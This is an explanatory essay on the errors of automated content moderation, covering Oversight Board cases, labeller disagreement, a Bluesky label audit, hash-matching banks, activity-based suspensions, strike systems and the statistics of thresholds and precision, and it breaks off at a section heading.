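A working system made this kind of mistake when it removed the Brazilian breast cancer post from Instagram. The Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* describes a single pink image, posted in October 2020 for the "Pink October" campaign. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, with descriptions below them such as "ripples", "clusters" and "wounds". Five of the photographs showed uncovered female nipples.

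The nudity classifier correctly detected nudity as Facebook defined it. But the rule made exceptions, including one for breast cancer awareness, so a system applying it has to establish both that a nipple is visible and that no exception covers the image. This system relied only on the evidence of visible nipples. The image's title, descriptions and colour pointed to the exception, but the software failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese.

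The Board also noted that because the rule treated women's nipples differently from men's, the software's mistakes mainly affected women's expression. It added that the rule's stated aims included stopping images of children and images shared without consent, but that separate policies already covered both. Nothing suggested that these photographs had been shared without consent.

The user appealed, but Facebook didn't restore the post until December, after the campaign month was over and the Board had taken up the case (on 1 December, according to Meta). Whether software or a person made the decision affects how the mistake can be repaired, although Facebook told the Board that all that mattered was whether the outcome was right. A person who misses the title can read it again, but a classifier that doesn't use the title will make the same mistake on the next poster. Even after Meta's repair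 in July 2021, the software sent at least some breast cancer posts to human reviewers instead of applying the exception itself.

### What a majority vote hides

So far, each item has had one correct answer, but labellers often disagree, and most training sets settle the matter by majority vote. Suppose ten people label four comments, and the first is called toxic by all ten, the second by six, the third by four and the last by none. By majority vote, the first two comments are toxic and the last two are fine. A model that gives those four answers scores 100% against the majority labels. But the ten people cast 40 votes, and the model agrees with only 32 of them (10 + 6 + 6 + 10), or 80%. On the two disputed comments it agrees with 60%, only slightly better than tossing a coin. If the same four people were in the minority on both, the model has learned to give the opposite of their answer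 each time.

Some of those losing votes are slips, where a labeller misread the comment or would have answered differently on another day. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to separate slips from settled opinions. It uses a dataset from Jigsaw, which makes Perspective, of 1.8 million comments, each rated as toxic or not by four to ten people. Some raters had unknowingly rated the same comment twice, which gave about 100,000 repeated ratings.

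On comments that split raters about six to four, people contradicted their own earlier answer 29.1% of the time. If a rater slips with probability *p*, her two answers will differ when exactly one of them is a slip, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Setting that equal to 0.291 gives a *p* of about 0.176. For a comment that six out of ten raters call toxic, Gordon and colleagues correct for slips at that rate and estimate that 54% of the ratings express a settled view that the comment is toxic, 28% a settled view that it isn't, and 18% are slips. About a third of the settled views therefore disagree with the majority.

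They then imagined a model that reproduced every majority verdict in the dataset perfectly, and compared its answers with the raters' settled opinions. Its precision was 0.77. Its recall was 0.49, which means that about half of all the settled opinions that a comment was toxic came from people whom the majority had outvoted. They also measured ROC AUC, the chance that a model will score a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. When the comparison was with settled opinions instead of majority verdicts, the imaginary model's score fell from 1 to 0.73. The score of a real model, built to a popular design from a public competition, fell from 0.97 to 0.73, so a better algorithm would have gained almost nothing.

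The same correction had little effect on tasks with an agreed answer. A perfect model for identifying which sense of a word a sentence uses kept 99.7% of its accuracy, and one for recognising objects in small photographs kept 91%. For rating the believability of news articles, the figure was 63%, but it came from only 50 articles and a rougher estimate of slips.

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found some form of disagreement about toxicity on 85% of comments. Even when participants all agreed that a comment was toxic, they disagreed about whether it was, for example, a threat or an insult.

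A platform might reply that it wants labellers to apply its policy, whatever their own opinions. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call this prescriptive labelling. They use "descriptive labelling" for cases where a researcher wants each person's own view. (Balagopalan and colleagues use "descriptive" for their factual version.) To compare the two, Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

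| What the group received | Average agreement | Agreement beyond chance (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. The short definition made no difference to agreement. People who received it disagreed over much the same posts as people who gave their own opinion, so they were probably relying on opinion too. Detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement. The experiment was small and used one set of posts, but it supports the platforms' reasons for writing long policies.

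Consistent labels can still be wrong. A classifier trained on consistent labels for "shaheed" would have learned the error in Meta's rule very accurately. Balagopalan and colleagues add that even the annotators in Röttger's prescriptive group were answering a factual question, whether a post met the criteria for hate speech, and nobody asked them whether a platform should act against it. Long guidelines may therefore make labels consistent without making them less harsh.

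Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement between labellers who have the same guidelines as a reason to investigate. Either someone has misapplied the guidelines, or the guidelines don't settle the case. Most datasets make it hard to tell which because, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out, labellers usually record a verdict without the guideline behind it. If two people disagree about the woman's post, a developer can't see whether one of them overlooked the exception for quoted abuse or read it and thought her intention was unclear. The paper proposes storing the relevant guidelines with each label. That would take labellers longer, but it would let a platform correct all the affected labels together when it changes a clause.

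When guidelines don't settle how to label a comment, someone has to choose whose opinion counts. Majority voting implicitly favours the views most common among the labellers. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) proposed an alternative called "jury learning", in which a model predicts how different kinds of people would label a comment and the moderator chooses the makeup of the jury. On a forum where women and Black people are frequent targets, for example, the moderator could include more of them. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), moderators who tried the system chose more diverse juries than the original pool of labellers, and the verdict on toxicity changed in 14% of cases. Those changes are corrections only if these juries were the right ones to ask.

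### Quotations, slurs, dialects and small languages

Some acceptable posts resemble violations because they contain the same words. In 2024, Gligorić and colleagues tested models on replies that oppose hateful or false claims. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12% of replies to hatred of Jews and 9% of replies to hatred of people of colour, but only about 1% of replies to hatred of women and none of the replies to hatred of disabled people. The models seem to have reacted partly to the names of the groups.

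They also did worse on replies with quotation marks. Among replies correcting false claims, GPT-4 flagged 25% of those with quotation marks and 10% of those without. This is probably because people tend to quote word for word when the original is extreme, so the reply repeats the worst of the language it opposes. Replies with words such as "fake", "lying" and "misleading" were more likely to pass, while "please", "vaccine" and "mRNA" were more common in replies that GPT-4 flagged. A patient explanation of how an mRNA vaccine works was therefore more at risk of being flagged than a simple accusation of lying. An older model, trained to detect fake news, flagged 98% of the corrections.

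The researchers corrected many of these errors by explaining the difference between use and mention in the prompt, giving some examples and asking GPT-4 to reason step by step. Its wrong flags on replies to hate speech fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of real hate speech it caught fell slightly, from 80% to 78%. For misinformation, wrong flags fell from 10.2% to 4.2%. GPT-4 could evidently recognise many quotations once told that they mattered, which suggests that part of the original problem lay in the instructions. The risk is that people who want to spread an insult can present it as a quotation.

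Reclaimed slurs are harder to handle, because acceptable and unacceptable posts may have identical wording. A gay man may greet his friends with a word that would be an attack from a stranger. A classifier that receives only the text must give identical posts the same score. If 90 out of 100 such training posts are attacks and 10 are greetings, the usual training method will push that score towards 0.9. At any threshold below that, the system removes the greetings along with the attacks. More examples in the same proportion won't help. The system would need information about who is speaking to whom, and a platform may have good reasons not to keep records of which users are gay. People also disagree about who may use such words, as Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge, so some cases will remain disputed whatever information the system has.

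Labellers can introduce errors when they judge posts written in dialect. Röttger and colleagues cite research by Maarten Sap and others, published in 2019 and 2021, which found that labellers who weren't Black were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A labeller who doesn't speak the dialect may hear hostility in a phrase that its speakers use affectionately. If that happens often enough, the classifier learns to treat features of the dialect as signs of abuse, even in posts that aren't hostile. Ordinary testing won't reveal this because the test labels come from the same people, so when the model flags a friendly post that they also misread, the test counts it as correct. In the 2019 study, instructions that drew labellers' attention to dialect reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. Röttger and colleagues recommend a varied group of labellers even when they all apply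 the same guidelines.

Many languages have few labelled examples, so some companies train one model on many languages together, using patterns from English, which has plenty of text, to make up for the shortage. The Oversight Board doubted how well this would work for Amharic, which tens of millions of people speak in Ethiopia. A model trained largely on text that software has translated from English may capture the literal meaning of an Amharic phrase but fail to detect that it is a joke. It may then remove the joke, and it may also miss an insult that has no English equivalent. This is a reasonable concern, but the Board gave no error rates for Amharic to confirm it. The Board also warned companies against relying on average scores. If 90% of a test set is in English and a model gets 95% of that right, it can get half of the rest wrong and its overall accuracy will still be above 90%. Errors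 also occur in languages with far more speakers and text than Amharic, such as Portuguese, the language of the breast cancer case.

### What an audit of Bluesky found

Researchers can rarely check such errors on a working platform, because companies keep their decisions private. But Bluesky, a social network with about 40 million users, publishes every label that its moderation service applies. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) collected 10.7 million of these labels on posts from 2025 for *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*. Software applied most of them. Half of the "porn" labels, for example, appeared within about six seconds of the post. The median delay for "rude" labels was more than eight days, and Bluesky confirmed in its own report that people apply them.

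Two of the researchers read 1,000 labelled posts and judged whether each was harmful, with a third deciding when they disagreed. The sample had roughly the same number of posts for each of nine labels.

| Label | Applied mainly by | Share that the auditors also found harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Porn | Software | 100% |
| Nudity | Software | 94% |
| Self-harm | Software | 92% |
| Sexual | Software | 86% |
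| Graphic media | Software | 80% |
| Sexual art | People, mostly after appeals | 95% |
| Threat | People | 89% |
| Intolerant | People | 67% |
| Rude | People | 51% |

The auditors agreed with the service on 83.7% of the posts. They counted agreement whenever both sides thought a post was harmful, even if they would have chosen different labels. The figure weights "rude" and "porn" equally, although Bluesky applied the "porn" label over 30 times as often. If the results for each label hold for all the posts that carry it, the auditors would have agreed with about 95% of the year's labels for harm.

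The auditors disagreed with the service on 163 posts, about two-thirds of which carried labels that people apply. Singh and colleagues attribute many of these disagreements to missing context. Almost all the "rude" posts in the sample were replies, and the auditors read each reply without the post it answered. "You would say that" may be banter between friends or the latest message in weeks of harassment. Bluesky's moderators may well have seen the rest of the thread. If so, they knew more than the auditors whose labels served as the reference, and some of the apparent false positives were the auditors' mistakes.

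Missing conversations probably don't explain all the disagreement. The auditors agreed with the service on 91% of original posts and 72% of replies, which seems to support the explanation. But replies are concentrated in the categories that people argue about most. Within the "intolerant" category, agreement was slightly higher for replies (68%) than for original posts (61%), and the same was true of threats (91% and 81%). These categories had only 23 and 16 original posts. Still, if the missing thread were the main problem, agreement should have been lower for replies in each category. Many of these posts look like contested cases, on which a moderator and an auditor might have disagreed even with the same information.

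Disputes over the labels that software applies more often involved ambiguous images. When Singh and colleagues looked closely at 50 of the disputed posts, they found body art that resembled self-harm, film stills labelled as graphic, and pop album covers labelled as sexual content. They didn't count how many disputes each cause accounted for. The software also misclassified drawings, and moderators applied the label for sexual art mainly when artists appealed those mistakes.

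The design of the system makes such errors likely. Bluesky sends each image to Hive, whose classifier returns scores for around a hundred visual concepts, such as sexual activity, self-harm or a lot of blood. A separate program then uses fixed rules to turn the scores into labels. For example, a self-harm score of 0.96 or more produces the "self-harm" label. Bluesky published these rules in 2024 and may have changed them since, but the published version flagged 93% of the 336 labelled images that the researchers ran through it. Balagopalan and colleagues tested this same arrangement, in which a model detects the facts and an if-then rule turns them into a verdict.

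Under Bluesky's policy, the "self-harm" label is for posts that promote self-harm. Singh and colleagues found it on a group of posts that shared an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back. The users were protesting against the erasure of the history of slavery. Other people had inflicted the man's wounds, and the posts didn't promote self-harm. Scars on skin are a common sign of self-harm in photographs, so an image classifier could easily give this one a high score. The political point was in the accompanying text, which the published rules for images don't take into account.

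## Removals based on copies and activity patterns

Bluesky's image classifier analysed what the photograph of the enslaved man showed but ignored the text posted with it. Platforms also use two methods that do not analyse what a post shows. File matching checks whether a file is a copy of one on a list, and activity monitoring measures how much an account does in a given time.

### How a bank of fingerprints works

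Matching software compares the fingerprints of files, not the files themselves. In a simple version, each fingerprint might be a string of 64 ones and zeros, and the software might count two files as copies if their strings differ in at most five places. A banned photograph and a slightly darker copy of it might differ in two places, so the software would count them as copies. Two unrelated photographs would differ in about 32 places, because each digit has an even chance of matching.

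Meta calls its lists Media Matching Service banks. According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), each bank serves one policy or part of one, and Meta programs whether the system deletes a copy, covers it with a warning screen, or leaves it up because a reviewer has already approved the image. For some banks, the system checks files during upload, before anyone can see them, and for some it also searches posts already on the platform.

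Meta therefore decides what to do with an image before anyone writes the post containing it. Suppose a bank set to delete copies contains a photograph of people killed in a terrorist attack. A supporter of the attackers posts it with a boast, a reporter with an account of the attack, a survivor with a condemnation, and someone else with a bitter joke about the government's promises of security. The software calculates the fingerprint from the picture alone, so it deletes all four posts, although the rules may well allow three of them. More training can't fix this, because matching doesn't learn from examples. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), an American digital rights group, recommended that Meta automatically remove only material that breaks its rules in every context, and send other matches to a human reviewer.

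Known images of child sexual abuse meet that condition. Sharing them is illegal in most countries whatever the reason, so there are almost no exceptions for the software to miss, and a match is strong evidence of a violation. Matching is also fast, and comparing short strings takes little computing power. After a gunman filmed his attack in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022, Meta added several versions of the video to a database to help it find and remove copies. One person's decision covers every later copy in any language, so reviewers don't have to watch the same killing hundreds of times.

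### The Colombian police cartoon

The same efficiency increases the harm from a wrong entry in a bank. In September 2020, during widespread protests in Colombia after a police killing, a Facebook user posted a cartoon as a comment. It imitated the crest of the National Police but showed three officers kicking and beating a person on the ground. Its motto was "Bolillo y Pata", which Meta translated as "Baton and Kick".

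The cartoon broke none of Meta's rules, but a reviewer mistakenly added it to an image bank for the policy on criminal organisations. Meta told the Oversight Board that two reviewers had to agree before an image entered the banks for that policy, so either two people made the same mistake or the safeguard failed. In January 2022, 16 months after the user posted the comment, the system matched it with the bank and removed it. The comment had received only three views and no reports. The user appealed, and Meta upheld the removal under its violence and incitement policy instead. It later accepted that both decisions were wrong.

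The system also removed other people's copies. Users appealed against 215 of the removals, and reviewers reversed 210 of them (98%). But the cartoon stayed in the bank, so the system could go on removing other copies. The successful appeals set off an alert to Meta's engineers at about the time the user's comment was removed. Meta still hadn't reviewed the entry a month later, when the Board raised the case. The company then took the cartoon out of the bank, restored the remaining posts and cancelled the penalties attached to them.

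The 98% figure is weak evidence of how accurate matching is in general, because all the appeals concerned one picture. The figure of 215 covers only people who appealed, not everyone affected. Meta gave the Board the total number of removals but barred it from publishing that number, saying the number did not accurately reflect the quality of the system.

When a bank stores a reviewer's decision, any mistake applies to every copy. Suppose, for illustration, that people post 1,000 copies of an acceptable cartoon and that a reviewer has a 1 in 20 chance of misjudging it. If a different reviewer judges each copy, about 50 disappear. If one reviewer's decision goes into a bank, there is a 1 in 20 chance that all 1,000 disappear, and otherwise they all stay up. The average number of wrongful removals is 50 either way, but a mistake in the bank removes the cartoon from the platform entirely, which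 for political satire is much worse than losing a few copies.

Requiring a second reviewer to agree would cut the chance of a wrong entry to 1 in 400 if the two made their mistakes independently. The average would then be 2.5 wrongful removals, far fewer than with separate reviewers. But two people with the same training and instructions will tend to misread the same pictures, so the real benefit is smaller.

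Software faults can also cause wrongful removals. The Center for Democracy & Technology notes that in the first quarter of 2022, Meta restored more than 413,000 items that a bug in its matching technology had wrongly flagged.

Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, which includes the company's reply to the Board, describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that Meta expected more of its teams to adopt. Once an image has had a few successful appeals, and these make up a reasonable share of all its appeals, the system stops acting on it until someone reviews it again. Staff can then move an acceptable image to an "ignore" bank, which protects later copies from removal. With 210 successes in 215 appeals, this would probably have stopped the removals early. It would help less when users rarely appeal, and they may not even notice the removal of an old comment that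 few people saw.

The Board also asked Meta to publish how often it mistakenly adds acceptable content to its banks. Meta declined, partly because later stages of moderation may correct earlier errors. In the cartoon case, the later stage corrected the errors on 210 posts but left the faulty entry in place.

### Activity as a sign of abuse

Platforms can't find some kinds of abuse by examining posts. A program that copies thousands of profiles may never post anything, and a network of fake accounts may publish messages that would be harmless coming from real people. Platforms also look at how often an account posts, shares or comments, and how quickly it opens pages. A program can open hundreds of profiles in the minute a person might take to open a few. Checking the rate takes little computation, works in any language, and can let the platform stop the program while it is still running.

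High activity is only indirect evidence of abuse. A fire service may post constantly during a flood, and a campaign is likely to be busiest on the day of its largest event. A real organisation may also use software for some of the work on its account.

Meta's systems made a mistake of this kind on Saturday 17 October 2026. Opponents of President Donald Trump were holding nearly 3,000 events across the United States, by the organisers' count, largely to encourage early voting in the midterm elections. At about 1:30 pm Eastern time, during the events, Meta suspended the Instagram account that the No Kings Coalition, the alliance behind them, was using to reach its supporters. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, the coalition (2026) said that the page became visible again at 3:03 pm but that its administrators couldn't get back in until 5:41 pm.

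Mint's *Outrage as Meta mistakenly suspends ‘No Kings Coalition’ Instagram account* reports two explanations from Meta. On Saturday its spokesman Andy Stone blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The organisers replied that they had posted only a handful of times. On Sunday Stone said the trigger had been the account's "reading" activity. A tool using Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, had been opening profiles, posts and hashtags at about four times the normal rate, in intense bursts. An automated review about an hour later found the suspension was a mistake and restored the page. Stone didn't say which tool it was, who was running it or why.

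*Meta apologises for ‘No Kings’ Instagram blackout as organisers demand answers*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes Stone as saying that the requests "resembled automated bot traffic". If his account is right, the system correctly detected automated software but wrongly treated its use as grounds for taking down a real organisation's page. Limiting how fast the account could open pages would have been a more fitting response, because it would have dealt with the automated reading and left the page up for people looking for a protest.

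The organisers suspected a political motive. In their letter, they asked whether Meta had been in contact with the Trump administration about the protests, and why the #NoKings hashtag had stopped showing posts on Instagram's desktop site for part of the afternoon. Five Democratic senators took up the case, according to The New Republic's *Van Hollen Demands Answers From Zuckerberg Over No Kings Accounts*. In his letter, Senator Chris Van Hollen called Meta's "shifting explanations" alarming. The magazine also noted that Meta had given money to Trump and to projects associated with him.

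The timing and the change of explanation are good reasons to investigate, but they don't establish a motive. A company that comments before its engineers have finished checking may well have to correct itself, and a system that reacts to bursts of activity is most likely to make mistakes on a campaign's busiest day. Meta's enforcement records should show what triggered the suspension and whether a person was involved. The coalition asked the company to release them.

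On 20 October the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) issued a statement criticising "recurring enforcement failures" in Meta's handling of elections. They said Meta's mistake-prevention systems should have caught the error and that it was unclear why No Kings wasn't in cross-check, a programme that lets Meta require human review before it acts against selected accounts. They also criticised Meta for wrongly enforcing its fraud policies against the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during his re-election campaign. Meta blamed technical errors for the loss of some of his advertisements and denied favouring either candidate, according to The Korea Times' *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation*.

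Cross-check might well have kept the No Kings page up, but it only protects accounts that Meta has selected in advance. A local group organising its first march could trigger the same automated flag, and Meta would have had no reason to select it.

### From a removal to a lost account

Meta suspended No Kings in a single step, but it can also penalize an account gradually through strikes, which it may add when it removes a post. Meta's *Restricting accounts* lists the consequences for most violations on Facebook.

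| Strikes | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 | A warning |
| 2 to 6 | Temporary loss of some features, such as posting in groups |
| 7 | No posting or commenting for 1 day |
| 8 | No posting or commenting for 3 days |
| 9 | No posting or commenting for 7 days |
| 10 or more | No posting or commenting for 30 days |

If the violations continue, Meta disables the account. Meta's *Counting strikes* explains that strikes expire after a year, and that for most violations Meta doesn't give strikes for posts more than 90 days old. For more severe violations, the limit is four years. Meta treats violations of its dangerous organisations policy as more severe, so even a 16-month-old cartoon could lead to a strike.

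Strikes help Meta identify people who ignore warnings. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerned an Instagram account that had more than 70,000 followers and had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta had already restricted the account ten times. The Board upheld a permanent ban mainly because of the threats, but the owner's failure to respond to earlier penalties strengthened the case.

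A count of strikes is good evidence only if the strikes are independent. Suppose one removal in 20 is a mistake. If the mistakes are unrelated, the chance that ten strikes are all wrong is about one in ten trillion. But if an activist posts the police cartoon ten times over several weeks and the system removes each copy as it appears, all ten strikes depend on the same entry in the bank. The chance that they are all wrong is then one in 20, and Facebook could bar her from posting for a month because of one reviewer's mistake. Meta may combine several removals into one strike if it makes them together without notifying the user each time, but that wouldn't help her because her copies are removed one at a time.

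The Oversight Board warned in 2024 that because automation works so quickly, violations can accumulate and lead to an account being disabled. Meta cancels a strike if it later finds that the post was acceptable, but by then the user may already have served the penalty.

The penalties are also hard to follow. In the bullseye case, the Board found that Meta listed the 30-day restriction at five strikes on one page and at ten on another. Instagram doesn't temporarily suspend accounts for policy violations. The only restriction before a permanent ban is on live broadcasting, which is available only to people with more than 1,000 followers. People with smaller accounts may therefore receive warnings but face no restriction that affects them until they are banned.

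For the most serious violations, such as posting child sexual exploitation content, Meta can close an account over a single post instead of waiting for strikes to build up. Matching is most reliable on known images of this kind, but an image added to the database by mistake would also do the most damage in this category, because everyone who shared it could lose their account at once. Many of the more than 750 public comments in the bullseye case came from people who said Meta had banned them over such content when they had never posted any, though the comments don't show what kind of detection was responsible.

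## Thresholds, rarity and published error rates

Most posts break no rules, which makes it hard for any moderation system to be precise. A classifier that misjudges only one acceptable post in a hundred may still remove more acceptable posts than violating ones.

### The effect of rarity

Let *p* be the share of posts that break the rules, *r* the recall, and *f* the false-positive rate, meaning the share of acceptable posts that the system removes. Out of all posts, the system rightly removes a share *pr* and wrongly removes a share (1 − *p*)*f*. Precision is the rightful removals divided by all removals:

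precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose users publish a million posts, 1% of which break the rules, and the system has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It removes 9,000 of the 10,000 violating posts. It also removes 1% of the 990,000 acceptable posts, which is 9,900. Precision is 9,000 out of 18,900, or about 48%, so slightly more than half of the removed posts were acceptable.

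The same software would have a precision of 91% if 10% of posts broke the rules, but only 8% if one post in a thousand did. Real violations are rare. Google (2022) estimated that violating videos received 0.10% to 0.11% of views on YouTube in the third quarter of that year. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts nudity and sexual activity at 0.07% to 0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. Both figures count views after the platforms had removed the content they caught, so violations are probably more common among new uploads. Even if 1% of posts break the rules, a system with 90% recall needs a false-positive rate of about 0.1% to reach 90% precision.

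Precision therefore depends on what people post as well as on the software. If spammers add another 10,000 violating posts to the example and the system catches 90% of them, its precision rises to about 65%, although it still deletes the same 9,900 acceptable posts. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is even less informative. The original system wrongly deletes 9,900 posts and misses 1,000 violations, so it makes 10,900 mistakes in a million decisions and its accuracy is 98.9%. A system that removed nothing would make 10,000 mistakes and have an accuracy of 99%.

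### Choosing a threshold

A platform can trade recall against false positives by moving its threshold, and the best place for it depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *q* be the probability that a post breaks the rule, C_FP the cost of a wrongful removal and C_FN the cost of a miss. Removing the post has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)C_FP, because removal is a mistake only if the post is acceptable. Leaving it up has an expected cost of *q*C_FN. Removal is the cheaper choice when *q*C_FN is greater than (1 − *q*)C_FP, which rearranges to:

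*q* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If missing a violation and wrongly removing a post are equally bad, the threshold for removal is 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad as a wrongful removal, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The system then removes a post that scores just over 10%, even though the post has almost a 90% chance of being acceptable. Most removals near that threshold are therefore mistakes, even when the system works as intended.

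The table compares three thresholds for an invented set of a million posts, 10,000 of which break the rules. The classifier gives 6,000 posts a score of 0.95, 3,000 a score of 0.60 and 8,000 a score of 0.20, and the rest score close to zero. Each wrongful removal has a weight of 1 and each miss a weight of 9.

| Threshold | Posts removed | Wrongly removed | Violations missed | Precision | Recall | Total cost |
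|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6,000 | 300 | 4,300 | 95% | 57% | 39,000 |
| 0.5 | 9,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 | 83% | 75% | 24,000 |
| 0.1 | 17,000 | 7,900 | 900 | 54% | 91% | 16,000 |

The lowest threshold is the best choice with these weights, although nearly half of the removals it produces are wrong. If both kinds of mistake had a weight of 1, the middle threshold would be best. A platform's low precision may therefore result from poor software, or from a low threshold chosen to avoid missing violations.

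All this assumes that the scores are calibrated, so that 10% of the posts scoring 0.10 break the rule. Scores can easily be miscalibrated, because developers often train a classifier on data with a far higher share of violations than the live platform has. Suppose half of the training posts are violations. A score of 0.9 then means that posts like this one were nine times as common among the violations as among the acceptable posts. On a platform where violations are outnumbered 99 to 1, the odds that such a post breaks the rule are 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. A company that read the score as a 90% probability and removed these posts would take down eleven acceptable posts for every violation. Developers can correct the scores by checking them against human verdicts on a random sample of live posts, though errors in the verdicts will affect the correction.

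The harm from each kind of error is harder to settle than the scores. Missing an image of child abuse may be worse than many wrongful removals, but even one wrongful removal may be worse than missing a rude reply. A wrongful removal also does more harm when the user loses an account rather than a comment.

The platform can also send posts to human reviewers. Suppose that checking a post counts as a loss of 0.5 on the same scale and that reviewers are always right. Leaving a post up has a lower expected loss than checking it when 9*q* is below 0.5, or a score under about 6%. Deleting it unchecked has a lower expected loss than checking it when 1 − *q* is below 0.5, or a score over 50%. Posts with scores in between should go to a reviewer. If reviewers become unavailable, the threshold for deletion falls from 50% to 10%. In the table's example, the software would then delete the 8,000 posts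 scoring 0.20, including 6,400 that reviewers would have left up.

### YouTube without its reviewers

YouTube faced roughly this situation in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic kept many of its reviewers at home. Reviewers normally check much of what its software flags, and every quarter they clear millions of flagged videos. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company could either limit the software to what the remaining reviewers could check, which would keep accuracy high but leave more violations up, or let the software remove many videos that nobody had checked.

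YouTube knowingly accepted lower accuracy in order to remove more videos involving violent extremism or child safety. Removals of videos that its systems suspected of violations in those areas more than tripled. The child-safety removals included dares and challenges that were posted innocently but might endanger minors.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 | July to September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
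| Videos removed | 5.6 or 6.1 million | 11.4 million | 5.6 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 | 271,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 | 29,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.5% |

TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives 5.6 million removals for the first quarter and Tubefilter (2020) gives 6.1 million, but the share reinstated rounds to 0.7% with either figure. The figures for 2022 come from Google.

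The number of reinstatements sets a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. YouTube reversed 161,000 removals, so it made at least that many mistakes, provided that the reversals were corrections and not favours. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), three Meta employees, point out in their theoretical paper *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that this minimum holds however unrepresentative the people who appeal may be. The true number could be much higher, since fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal. About half of those appeals succeeded, but it would be wrong to apply that rate to all 11.4 million removals, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case.

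People in lockdown may also have uploaded different videos, so the comparison between quarters doesn't isolate the effect of the policy. In 2022, owners appealed about 5% of removals, a larger share than in 2020, yet far fewer of them won. This is modest evidence that the 2020 removals were less accurate, and that reinstatements didn't rise merely because more people appealed.

YouTube also reduced the harm done by its mistakes. It didn't give strikes for videos removed without human review unless it had very high confidence in the violation, and it put more staff on appeals. The reasoning behind the threshold formula justifies a lower threshold when wrongful removals do less harm. According to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020), 42% of the removed videos had no views and another 24% had ten or fewer. Removing videos this early protects viewers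 best, but an innocent uploader may lose a video before anyone has watched it.

In September 2020 YouTube brought back more of its human reviewers. Neal Mohan, its chief product officer, said YouTube had decided to err on the side of protecting users because machines "couldn't be as precise as humans". *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020) quotes a Financial Times report that the extra removals included "a significant proportion that broke no rules".

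### Meta asks for more confidence

In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta's automated filters would look only for illegal content and severe violations, and would need much higher confidence before removing anything. For lesser violations, the company would wait until somebody reported a post. In the speech, transcribed by Hendrix (2025) in *Transcript*, he acknowledged that "we're going to catch less bad stuff".

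According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and one or two in ten of those removals may have been mistakes, excluding large spam attacks. Meta then switched off the automated systems that made the most mistakes while it worked on them, gave other classifiers more information, raised thresholds and sometimes required several layers of review. By the end of March it had halved its mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction in weekly mistakes at more than 75%.

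These are reductions in the number of mistakes, which a platform can achieve just by removing less. If it makes 150 mistakes in 1,000 removals and then halves its removals at the same error rate, it will make 75. The digital rights group SMEX called Meta's reduction a by-product of looking for fewer violations. That is probably partly right, since Meta did stop looking for some violations. But switching off the worst classifiers should also have increased the share of removals that were correct.

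The effect on harm is harder to establish. In March 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate warned in *More Transparency and Less Spin* that enforcement could halt in 97% of key areas, including hate speech and bullying. Meta's figures for the first quarter show no change on that scale. Bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Violent and graphic content increased much more over the following year and a half.

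| Period | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and its work to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and procedures, which changed how it labelled samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to its detection software |
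| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The share roughly tripled, but Meta changed how it measured it during that period, so the table doesn't show how much more violence people saw. Meta accepts that its effort to make fewer mistakes caused some of the early increase. It gave the same reason for a further rise in the second quarter of 2025, and said it had taken steps to limit the effect.

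Social Media Today reported that the share of bullying content that Meta found before users reported it had fallen by 20% over three quarters, and concluded that users were seeing more bullying. That doesn't follow directly, because the share would also fall if users reported everything promptly. Prevalence, which counts views, is better evidence of what people see, but it hardly reflects a cruel comment that only the victim and a dozen classmates read. Detecting that kind of bullying depends most on the victim reporting it.

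### Tens of millions of mistakes in a quarter

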